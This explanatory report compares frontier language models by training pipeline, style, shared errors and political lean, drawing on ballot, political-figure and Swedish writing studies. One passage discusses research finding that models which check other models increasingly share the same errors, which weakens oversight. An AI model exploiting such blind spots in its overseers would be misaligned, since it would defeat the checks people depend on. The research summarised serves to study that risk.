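# How alike frontier language models are beneath their political differences

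## How language models are made, and four ways they can be alike

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A few companies sell the most capable ones as rival assistants. In October 2026, the research group Convovo pressed two of these models to pick candidates in American elections. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that, among the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, 97% of those from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats and 92% of those from Grok 4.7, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, named Republicans. But both were also among the 105 models that Parikh (2026) asked to name a tree in *The One-Word Census*, and 95% of all the answers were "oak".

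Whether two models are alike depends on what one compares. It also helps to know which parts of a model's behaviour its maker chose on purpose, which requires a rough idea of how companies build models.

### From web text to finished product

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few of them.

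A language model is a program that contains a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The program cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the weights.

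Most of the computing goes into pretraining. Developers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and train the network to predict what remains, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and many opinions, but it only continues text. It may well follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. A company can influence the model's values at this stage by choosing what to filter out, but only crudely, because the remaining text still comes from writers of every persuasion.

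In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model to answer prompts by imitating example answers. For a prompt $x$ with example answer $y$, training lowers the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. With logarithms to base 2, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is 3 bits when the probability is 1/8 and 1 bit when it is 1/2. Whoever writes or buys the examples decides what a good reply to a question about immigration looks like, and the model learns to write similar replies.

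Models with identical pretraining can come out of this stage with different politics because they imitate different examples. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during training and asked the copies 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. They took five answers to each question and had another model, GPT-4o, classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined a model's "value" on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance. When they fine-tuned a Llama model of 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, its probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak in the first 9% of the training steps. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task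 instructions, its probability of a neutral stance changed by only 0.01, while its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

The Llama model probably learned its neutral answers from the chatbot in WildChat, another company's GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers often do it deliberately because it is a cheap way to give a "student" model some of the abilities of a stronger "teacher".

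The next stage is preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a human judge or a scoring model preferred. In one common method, developers first train a reward model on these pairs to score answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty, to make the language model produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty term that limits how far it moves from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

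Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimization on standard datasets changes a model's values rather little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly express the same values and differ in other ways. The effect varied by topic. On abortion, no stance shifted by more than 0.13 under any of the three methods they tried, but on climate change one method raised support by 0.27, a larger shift than Alpaca produced on immigration. When they built artificial pairs whose answers expressed conflicting values, preference optimization could substantially change the model's values, though the results depended on the method. This stage therefore gives a company real control over its model's values if it supplies pairs that conflict in this way. The study used public datasets and models of 3 to 8 billion weights, and frontier companies publish too little about their own data for outsiders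 to repeat it on their products.

Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a math problem is right or whether code runs. Because the reward depends only on correctness, this training has little direct effect on a model's political positions and more on which mistakes it makes.

The last place to set a model's values is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company, or a business building on its model, places ahead of the user's message in every conversation. These instructions might include "be brief," "give both sides" and "don't recommend candidates." The system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and a company can rewrite it in an afternoon. It is one of the things that distinguish a product from the model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which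 is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

Hidden text in a request makes it harder to measure the model itself. Convovo sent its ballot questions through the companies' programming interfaces and added no system prompt of its own. The consumer chat apps declined to answer the same question. Even through the programming interface, 林 noted, each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. Those tokens could account for some of Grok's apparent politics, but outsiders can't tell how much.

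### Four levels of likeness

Researchers who ask whether models are alike have compared at least four things.

*Stated positions* are a model's answers to questions that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. *Style* is how a model writes on any subject, including its sentence length, punctuation, the words it uses often, and how it opens and closes a reply. Stylometry, which measures style by counting such features, began as a way to identify human authors. *Choice among equally good answers* is which reply a model gives when many would do, as with the tree. *Errors* are wrong answers to questions that have a right one. Two models can be compared both by which questions they miss and by whether they give the same wrong answer.

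Two models that are alike in one way may not be alike in the others. Suppose rival companies make two assistants, Heron and Marten. Heron favours more immigration and Marten favours less, but they write in the same style. Both praise the question, then write three short paragraphs with a dash in every second sentence. On a neutral subject, a reader could not tell which assistant had written a reply. Asked to name a tree, however, Heron nearly always answers "oak" and Marten nearly always answers "baobab". On an exam of 100 questions, each gets 20 wrong, but they miss only 4 of the same questions, which is about the overlap expected by chance.

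So Heron and Marten have opposite politics and the same style, make different choices, and err independently of each other. The way companies build models also allows the reverse. If Marten's maker rewrote its system prompt, Marten could agree with Heron on immigration the same day and still miss the same examination questions it missed before. Stated positions matter to a voter who asks for advice, but a hospital that uses Marten to check Heron's work should care about whether the two make the same errors. Their disagreement about immigration doesn't show that they err independently.

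### Repetition, similarity and correlation

Intra-model repetition and inter-model similarity are easy to confuse. Intra-model repetition is how alike one model's answers are when someone asks it the same thing many times. Inter-model similarity is how alike different models' answers are to the same prompt. A user whose assistant repeats itself may get something new from another company's assistant, but switching helps little if the two models give similar answers.

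Both have simple formulas for short answers. If Heron gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ and Marten gives it with probability $q_i$, two runs of Heron match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, and one run of each model match with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. If Heron answers "oak" 90% of the time and "maple" 10%, while Marten answers "baobab" 90% of the time and "maple" 10%, each model matches itself 82% of the time, but the two match each other only 1% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a real example. Parikh found that it answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while other models usually answer "cheddar".

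The opposite case is less obvious. Let both assistants spread their answers evenly over the same ten trees. Their habits are now identical, but any two answers, whether from one model or from both, match only 10% of the time. A low rate of matches between models therefore doesn't show that they differ, and one has to compare it with the rate at which each model matches itself. (The rate between two models can never exceed the geometric mean of their two repetition rates, so models that agree nearly always must also repeat themselves nearly always.)

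Counting exact matches stops working once answers run to whole paragraphs, because two texts can make the same point without sharing a sentence. Many studies use embedding similarity instead. A trained neural network called an encoder converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts close in meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, but suppose one used only two and converted "The cat slept all afternoon" to (4, 3), "The cat napped until evening" to (3, 4) and "Bake at 180 degrees" to (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5, so the two cat sentences score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the first cat sentence and the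 recipe score (−12 + 12)/25 = 0.

The meaning of a given score depends on the encoder and the purpose. Bhatia and colleagues used a cosine of 0.5 as the cut-off for counting a training example as on the same topic as one of their questions, but two texts on the same topic can contradict each other. Embedding scores can also reflect differences in style rather than content. In Parikh's pilot on free-form answers, an embedding measure marked the Chinese model Ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but inspection showed that the distance came from wordiness and formatting. When Ernie had to answer in one word, it fell in the more conformist half of the panel.

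Errors need a different tool. Correlation measures how far two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that knowing one gives no help (of a straight-line kind, at least) in guessing the other. Heron and Marten are each wrong on 20% of the examination. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions, and 4 shared misses in 100 give a correlation of 0. If they shared all 20, it would be 1. With 12 shared misses it is

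$$\frac{0.12 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5.$$

A correlation of 0.5 between two models' errors can come entirely from item difficulty, meaning how hard a question is for models in general, so it may not be strong evidence that the models have something in common. Suppose that each model misses each of 80 easy questions with probability 0.05 and each of 20 hard ones with probability 0.8. Each model still gets 20 wrong on average. But two models that err independently on every question would now share 80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.8² = 13 misses on average, one more than the 12 that looked suspicious. Any claim that models agree "too much" therefore depends on a null model, an assumption about how much independent models would agree, and much of the dispute about how alike the models are is about which null model to use.

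Shared errors become a public matter when many people depend on the same few models. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where a region that plants a single variety of a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea inside one organisation, and uses "monoculture collapse" for the case where AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

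## Three views of how alike the models are

Researchers who compare models draw three conclusions. Some think that models from different companies share a core and differ only superficially (the shared-core view). Others think the differences are real and follow the makers' choices and worldviews (the maker view). Others say that models can't be called "too alike" until someone states how much independent models would agree (the baseline view). These groups overlap. Nikhil Garg co-wrote one of the main papers behind the shared-core view and a later one, among the main papers behind the baseline view, that re-examines the first paper's results.

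### A shared core under a thin layer

The case starts from how companies build models. They pretrain them on overlapping internet text and then reward them for similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods tend to assume one consensus notion of a good answer, even though people disagree about which of several good answers is best. If every company rewards the answer with the broadest approval, their models could come to favour the same answers even if the companies never look at each other's models. Jiang and colleagues also suspect that shared data and training on text written by other models play a part, but they leave the cause open because companies don't publish enough about their training.

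Shared errors are the strongest evidence for this view. Models can agree on a correct answer simply because it is correct, but there are usually several ways to be wrong, so when two models keep picking the same wrong answer, something else must have led them to it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from different companies do this, and that more accurate models do it more, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures. A customer who checks one company's model against another's may therefore not get an independent answer.

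Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) describe a safety risk in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. As models improve, people find their mistakes harder to spot, so they ask other models to check for them, but those models are also becoming more likely to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues also cite an argument from image-recognition research that systems with similar internal workings make similar mistakes. Shared mistakes might then suggest that models are deeply alike, but this inference is shaky because a misleading question can lead two quite different systems to the same wrong answer.

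None of these three papers studied politics. The claim that company differences are thin is inferred from the similarities they found elsewhere and from the fact that a company can change its model's stated opinions by rewriting a system prompt. However, Kim and colleagues found on both of their exam datasets that models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies.

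### Differences that follow the makers

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that building a model takes many decisions, each of which can introduce a worldview, intentionally or not.

Buyl and colleagues looked for such worldviews by asking models to describe political figures and measuring how favourable the descriptions were. The results changed with the language of the prompt, which might only reflect the text available in each language. But they also varied with the region a model came from, and even among American models answering in English, which the researchers take as a sign that design choices matter too. The prompts never asked for an opinion, so these differences could affect even a student who only wants to know who somebody was.

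Drawing on Michel Foucault, Antonio Gramsci and Chantal Mouffe, they also argue that neutrality is itself a cultural and ideological notion. If that's right, there is no neutral model underneath the company's additions, and whatever the models share is also a worldview. Mouffe wants competing ideologies to stay in open contest, so by her standard variety among models is healthy. The danger would be a market that one or a few models dominate.

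*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the case to style. Qiu and colleagues object to comparing two texts by a single embedding score, because it mostly reflects broad meaning and misses much of how the texts are written. When they measured many features separately, they found that models "say similar things in different words" and that each model has its own habits, such as how it opens and closes a reply. These habits appear during supervised fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues still concede a lot to the shared-core view by finding that models say similar things, since people who consult several models usually want different ideas more than different phrasing.

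*It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) likewise traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the stages after pretraining. This finding can support either side. Values added late might be called thin, because the company could presumably remove them just as late, but they might also be called real, because post-training is where a company decides what its product will be like. How hard the differences are to remove, and how far they reach into ordinary answers, matters more than the stage at which they were added.

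The evidence for the maker view is incomplete, however. Buyl and colleagues compared models but did not try to identify what caused the differences between them, so their paper's title claims more than the comparison supports. A match between a model's descriptions and what people expect of its home country or company does not show that the creators' own beliefs shaped the model.

### Too alike, compared with what?

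The previous section showed how item difficulty can make two independent models look correlated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) proves more generally that a flexible enough null model can explain away any amount of agreement.

For example, on the 100-question exam, Heron and Marten each missed 20 questions, 12 of them the same, which gave a correlation of 0.5. The questions fall into four types: 72 that both models got right, 8 that only Heron missed, 8 that only Marten missed and 12 that both missed. Within each type, each model's result is certain, so knowing one model's result doesn't help predict the other's, and the correlation disappears.

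Nobody would accept these as real types of question, because they just restate the results. But many null models lie between this one and one that ignores difficulty altogether, and they lead to different conclusions from the same data. The analyst therefore has to choose which causes of agreement to treat as expected, and can't settle that from the data. Suppose two companies train models on the same faulty textbook. An analyst who wants to know whether the models are independent should count the resulting errors as evidence of likeness, while one who wants to know whether they are alike beyond their shared training data should subtract them.

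A second difficulty works in the other direction. Researchers usually estimate how hard a question is from how many models miss it. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the result doesn't reveal the blind spot. Jo and colleagues stress this themselves. Their argument therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the models are diverse, and in one of their datasets they find some likeness that they can't explain away.

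*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to open-ended answers. Any two sensible replies to one prompt share a language, a topic and a rough length, so they score as similar even if they express different ideas. A fairer comparison uses replies to the same prompt that express different ideas. Against that comparison, the effect shrinks but doesn't vanish, and the paper leaves open whether the "hivemind" is real.

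They also want a comparison with people. Models asked for a metaphor about time mostly choose a river, but people have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, so the models may only be repeating a human favourite. This comparison is getting harder to make. Schaeffer and colleagues collected crowdsourced human answers in a small pilot but did not use them as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

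Comparing models with people shows whether readers lose variety when models replace human writers, while comparing them with hypothetical independent models shows whether a second model adds anything to the first. If people and models all say "oak", readers lose no variety, but a second model still adds nothing.

### What each view predicts

The papers don't state all the predictions below. For instance, neither Buyl and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues studied shared errors, so the entry on shared errors follows only from the idea that a maker's choices shape its models.

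| Level | Shared-core view | Maker view | Baseline view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated positions | Models differ where a company has tuned them and agree elsewhere | Lasting differences follow company and country, even in answers to neutral requests | Some agreement comes from the question, which may offer few options or have a popular answer |
| Style | One common assistant style with small variations | Each maker's models have recognisable habits | Much of the likeness comes from answering the same prompt |
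| Choice among equally good answers | The same favourites across companies | Similar broad ideas, with different details and wording | Models may favour what people favour |
| Errors | The same wrong answers across companies, especially among capable models | More shared errors within a company than between companies | Much of the overlap goes away after allowing for item difficulty |

Evidence of political differences does little to weaken the shared-core view, because people who hold it already expect some. The strongest evidence against it would be that the most capable models from different companies make errors independently of one another, after controlling for item difficulty as estimated from a varied set of models.

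The strongest evidence against the maker view would be that rewording a question moves a model's position as far as switching to another company's model does. This is a real concern, because earlier studies found that models answer questionnaires inconsistently and react to small changes in wording. Buyl and colleagues avoided questionnaires for this reason.

No finding can refute the demand for a baseline, but the demand would be much weaker if agreement stayed high under every reasonable null model and models also agreed with each other more than comparable people do. There is already some evidence for the second condition. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave more similar responses than pairs of humans in 12 of 13 languages, all but Basque. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that, when picking out the sentences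 that matter in a text, models agreed with each other several times more than with human readers.

Comparisons with people also need care. The same paper cites an old experiment in which people picked different sentences when they repeated this kind of task later. Some of the disagreement between people therefore comes from each person's own inconsistency, and a model that answers more consistently will look more conformist for that reason alone.

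### The separate dispute over harm

Knowing exactly how alike the models are would not tell us whether their likeness does any harm. If every bank uses one company's model, applicants face a monoculture even if that model is very different from its rivals. Models may also be alike because they are all correct, in which case their likeness may harm nobody.

Those who worry about models being alike draw on the farming analogy and expect one shock to make everyone who shares an algorithm fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that, without any such shock, a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by adopting one algorithm, even if it is the more accurate choice for each of them alone.

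Others worry about the person affected by the decision. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) summarises Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that an arbitrary hiring decision is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, but becomes concerning when a whole sector standardises on the same outcome. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) locates the harm in "severe bottlenecks", where repeated rejections lock someone out of many of life's opportunities at once.

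Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the usual objections fail and that the better ones are not decisive. They consider the analogy with farming hasty, and they doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere. They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm uses less information than several different ones together. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and the two papers are compatible because monoculture *can* lower the quality of decisions without being worse in general. It can also both help and hurt applicants in the same job market. When Kim and colleagues simulated job markets, having every firm use the same model left more applicants without a single interview, but when the simulation let firms fill their vacancies, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better.

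### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to eight questions.

1. How deep do the differences in values go? They could be confined to a few sensitive topics, or they could show up in any answer that touches on people and politics.
2. Do the models write alike? The answer may differ between broad features, such as grammar and emotional tone, and specific habits, such as opening phrases.
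3. Do they choose the same answer when many would do? Everyone here accepts that models have favourites. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters of metaphors for time, while Schaeffer and colleagues find one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. If the rare answers are already there, a better prompt might bring them out without any retraining.
4. Do they make the same mistakes? Goel and colleagues looked at item difficulty and concluded that it doesn't explain much of the trend they found. Jo and colleagues built it into their null model, and much of the apparent likeness went away.
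5. What is the right baseline? One has to choose between people and independent models, and then decide which people or which null model.
6. Where does the likeness come from? Common web text, common training methods and copying between companies are all candidates. Post-training may push both ways, since Qiu and colleagues found that it gave models distinct habits and later brought their meanings closer together.
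7. Is it growing? Goel and colleagues found more similar mistakes in more capable models. Qiu and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 models moved closer in broad meaning and further apart in many details of wording and presentation.
8. Does it do harm, and to whom? This depends on how many institutions use the same few models, and on whether one cares most about system-wide failure, lost information or the applicant whom everyone rejects.

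## How far the models differ in politics and moral values

AI companies often aim for political neutrality, but the term has several meanings. An assistant could be neutral by declining every political request, or by writing a speech for whichever side the user names. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues note in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) that some of these meanings are incompatible, so no model can satisfy them all.

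How far apart two companies' models are in politics depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's models, for example, can look neutral in one test and partisan in the next. When six companies' models wrote about Swedish politics, OpenAI's produced by far the most balanced texts. In Convovo's ballot study, nearly all the candidates another OpenAI model picked were Democrats. In the ChatGPT app, the company's model almost never recommends any candidate.

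### Describing political figures

To compare how models describe political figures, Buyl and colleagues selected 3,991 figures from a database built on Wikipedia, all prominent enough to have an article summary in each of the six official languages of the United Nations. They asked 19 models about these figures with plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its description of Snowden neutral.

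The researchers also tagged each figure with political causes, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, using 61 tags in all. For each combination of model and language, they averaged the scores of the figures who shared each tag. They then used a standard statistical method to find the directions in which the resulting sets of 61 averages varied most. One direction, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Google's Gemini was far out on the progressive side, along with Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values. Jais and Silma, Arabic-oriented models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, were at the other extreme. The next direction, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for 11.3%.

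The contrast between countries is easiest to see in how favourable the models were to particular political figures. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the maker and the language, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to either.

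Among the American models, Gemini and Grok differed most. Gemini was more favorable to figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, and Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Surprisingly, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. These were 2024 models, and later results look quite different. By 2026, OpenAI's model and Grok voted for opposite parties, and Gemini had an unremarkable profile in the Swedish study. The companies may have changed their models, or the tests may measure different things. Either way, a company's position in one study is a poor predictor of its position in the next.

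The Chinese results suggest that makers' beliefs may not be the main cause of such differences. Alibaba's model was more favourable to figures linked with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's leaned towards central planning and was more favourable to China and Russia relative to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu built its model for the Chinese market and that Alibaba wanted to compete abroad. If so, these models reflect each company's target customers at least as much as its creators' ideology.

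A weakness of the method is that each model rated its own descriptions in the second step. If Gemini and Grok wrote the same paragraph about an activist, but Gemini rated it as warm and Grok rated it as neutral, the study would record a political difference between two identical texts. Using one outside judge for all the models would have avoided this, but the ratings would then have reflected that judge's own politics.

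### Writing about Swedish politics

Most voters ask a chatbot to explain something or help them write, rather than to say which side it is on. Bruinsma and colleagues built their study around such requests ahead of Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions from three popular voting advice applications, online questionnaires that match users to parties, and added 10 of their own. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, policy briefs and social media captions, which they translated from a collection based on real user requests. They wrote three versions of each combination, one neutral, one that called the policy a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. In total, they sent 148,302 requests to six models, all in Swedish.

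Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every text that came back. A text that gave only the case for the proposition scored +2, a text mostly in favour scored +1, a balanced one 0, and texts against it −1 or −2. A model's position on a proposition is its average score over the 77 neutral requests, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and refused three times. Its position was

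$$\frac{2(11) + 1(1) + 0(25) - 1(17) - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46.$$

The researchers compared these positions across all 107 propositions using correlation and mean difference. The correlation shows how similarly two models rank the propositions, from most to least supported. The mean difference is the average gap between their positions, on a scale from −2 to +2. The table averages both measures over each model's five comparisons with the others. The last two columns count the propositions on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced and those on which at least half were wholly in favour.

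| Model | Correlation with the others | Mean difference from the others | Mostly balanced | Mostly one-sided support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 31 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 0.26 | 11 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.24 | 43 | 27 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22 | 31 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.77 | 0.43 | 77 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 9 | 50 |

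Grok correlates least with the other models, which lowers the other models' averages. The ten pairs that don't include Grok have an average correlation of about 0.85. The positions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral differ from one another by only about 0.18 points on average. Grok differs from these four by about 0.30 points and GPT by about 0.39. GPT differs mainly because it hedges. It ranks the propositions much as the others do but argues for them less strongly, whereas Grok ranks them differently.

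DeepSeek is in the group although its maker is Chinese. Buyl and colleagues found wide gaps between Chinese and American models, but their most striking examples involved dissidents and Communist leaders. Swedish voting guides include questions on aviation taxes and schools, on which a Chinese company has little reason to give its model a distinctive view. National differences between models may therefore be large on a few subjects and close to zero on most others.

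Bruinsma and colleagues also measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the large centre-left party, but this finding is weak because no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. For Grok, the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates were practically tied.

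The distances between models and parties are also hard to interpret, because the voting guides record each party's answer as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no middle option. A model that wrote balanced texts would score 0 on every proposition. That is 1 or 2 points from every party's answer, so its average distance from any party would be between 1 and 2. All 48 distances in the study fall within that range, from 1.45 to 1.92. A balanced model would also look closest to whichever party gave the fewest answers of −2 or +2, whatever that party stood for. The distances are more useful for comparing models with each other. Grok is 1.92 points from the Left Party, while the other models are between 1.71 and 1.78 away. It is 1.57 points from the nationalist Sweden Democrats, while the others are between 1.68 and 1.75 away.

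A similar study of American politics reportedly found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. If that is right, the companies' models shared a lean in American politics that is hard to detect in Swedish politics. Sweden's politics are generally further to the left, so the same texts may count as left-wing in America and ordinary in Sweden.

### Migration, crime and gender

The widest gaps between Grok and the others were on a recognisable set of topics.

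| Proposition | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Make immigrants qualify for welfare | +1.57 | +0.71 |
| Allow immediate deportation for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
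| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Imprison children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Permit life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

Grok is more conservative than the other models every time, including on the two gender propositions, one of which is conservative and the other progressive. This is good evidence of a real political difference, because a model that merely tended to agree with propositions would have supported both.

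On average, the other five models supported both adding a third legal gender and repealing the law that makes it easier to change one's legal gender, scoring about +0.8 on each. Few Swedish voters would hold both positions. The models also favoured imprisoning children, probably because even a "neutral" request invited agreement. The researchers' example is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that follows the instruction will argue for the euro. No model wrote mostly negative texts on any of the 107 propositions. A positive score therefore partly measures compliance with the request, and Grok's higher score on deportation could mean that it favours deportation more or that it more readily argues for it when asked.

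These nine propositions are 8% of the total but account for at least 22% of Grok's distance from the other models. On the remaining 98, Grok's average distance from another model is at most 0.30 points, and part of that comes from GPT's hedging. The gap is concentrated in a few topics but not confined to them. A user who asked Grok and Claude for help with a speech would probably notice little political difference if it were about childcare or energy, but would easily notice one if it were about migration.

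All of these scores depend on how one Google model labelled Swedish texts. The researchers set aside 540 responses for two people to label independently but had not finished that check when they published. A consistent labelling error could shift every model's score in the same direction, but it could create the contrast between Grok and the rest only if the error varied with which model wrote the text.

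### Changing the request

A rough comparison from the Swedish study suggests that rewording a request changes a model's position more than switching to another company's model does. When the request called a policy a good idea, the models argued for it in 83% to 93% of their texts, depending on the model. When the request called it a bad idea, they argued against it in 97% to 99%. Even if every remaining text had argued entirely for the other side, reversing the request would have moved each model's average position by at least 1.4 points. The largest average difference between any two models was 0.57 points, between GPT and Grok.

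This shows that the user's instructions matter more than the choice of company, but the models could still have positions of their own, just as a speechwriter who works for every party can. It also suggests that the companies all sell models that will argue either side of almost any question in Swedish politics, since only 0.9% of all the texts were refusals.

Changing the task without changing the side also affects what the models write. When only the kind of document varied, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour of a third legal gender and 37 against. On more than half of the propositions, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave no single kind of response in as many as half of their texts. A single essay is therefore weak evidence of a model's position, and differences between single answers from two assistants may mostly reflect chance and the kind of document requested.

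A model's political views also vary with the language it answers in. In Buyl and colleagues' study, models were more favourable to figures linked with human rights, equality and environmentalism when they answered in English, French or Spanish. They were more critical of the West in Russian and more sympathetic to China in Chinese. These differences resembled those between models from the regions where those languages dominate. But Gemini and Grok differed even when both answered in English, and most people use an assistant in only one language, so the differences within that language are the ones that affect them.

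### Forcing a choice

The widest political gap between two companies' models comes from Convovo's ballot study. According to 林, the researchers named a race, asked the model whom to vote for, and told it to choose one candidate without hedging or merely setting out both sides. They didn't list the candidates, so the models had to find them by web search. The main sample covered 479 races for Congress and governor, and the researchers asked each model about each race three times, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

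The headline figures of 97% and 92% leave out refusals. GPT-6.1 Sol refused 313 times and chose a Democrat 1,082 times, which is 75% of all its responses, including refusals. Grok 4.7 refused 375 times and chose a Republican 952 times, or 66%. The gap is still very large, and much larger than any in the Swedish study, where an earlier Grok and an earlier GPT had a good deal in common.

The two results can both be right, because forcing a choice magnifies small differences. Suppose two parties disagree on ten issues. An assistant called Heron agrees with the first party on issues 1 to 6 and with the second on the rest. Another, called Marten, agrees with the first party on issues 1 to 4 and with the second on the rest. Heron and Marten agree with each other on eight of the ten issues. But if each must vote for the party it agrees with more often, Heron will always vote for the first party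 and Marten for the second, and a ballot study will show 100% disagreement.

For the same reason, the 479 races are not 479 separate pieces of evidence about a model's politics. A model with a slight preference for one party can apply it in every race, as straight-ticket voters do. The ballot study is good evidence that the two models lean in opposite directions, but it is very weak evidence of how far. Races where the candidates break with their parties could reveal more about that, by showing whether a model follows the party label or the policies.

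Convovo also ran a version with web search turned off and the candidates' names and parties listed in the question. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Grok may have refused because it couldn't look anything up, or because the party labels made the question look more political. Since this version changed both things at once and left few Grok votes to compare with the originals, it doesn't show whether Grok's Republican lean came from the pages it found. It does show that how often Grok votes depends on the set-up, so the figure of 92% applies only to one configuration of the model.

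The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to vote, so one objection is that ordinary users never see these votes. OpenAI told reporters that tests through its programming interface don't represent what using ChatGPT is like. That is a fair point about ChatGPT, but other businesses build products on the same interface and may not add the same restraints. A hidden political lean could also affect what an app emphasises even when it declines to name a candidate, but this has to be tested in the apps themselves.

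### What voters get from the apps

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes such a test, run in the last four days before the American midterm elections. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states. Each user asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own account, twice with the memory feature on, which lets the app draw on earlier conversations, and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

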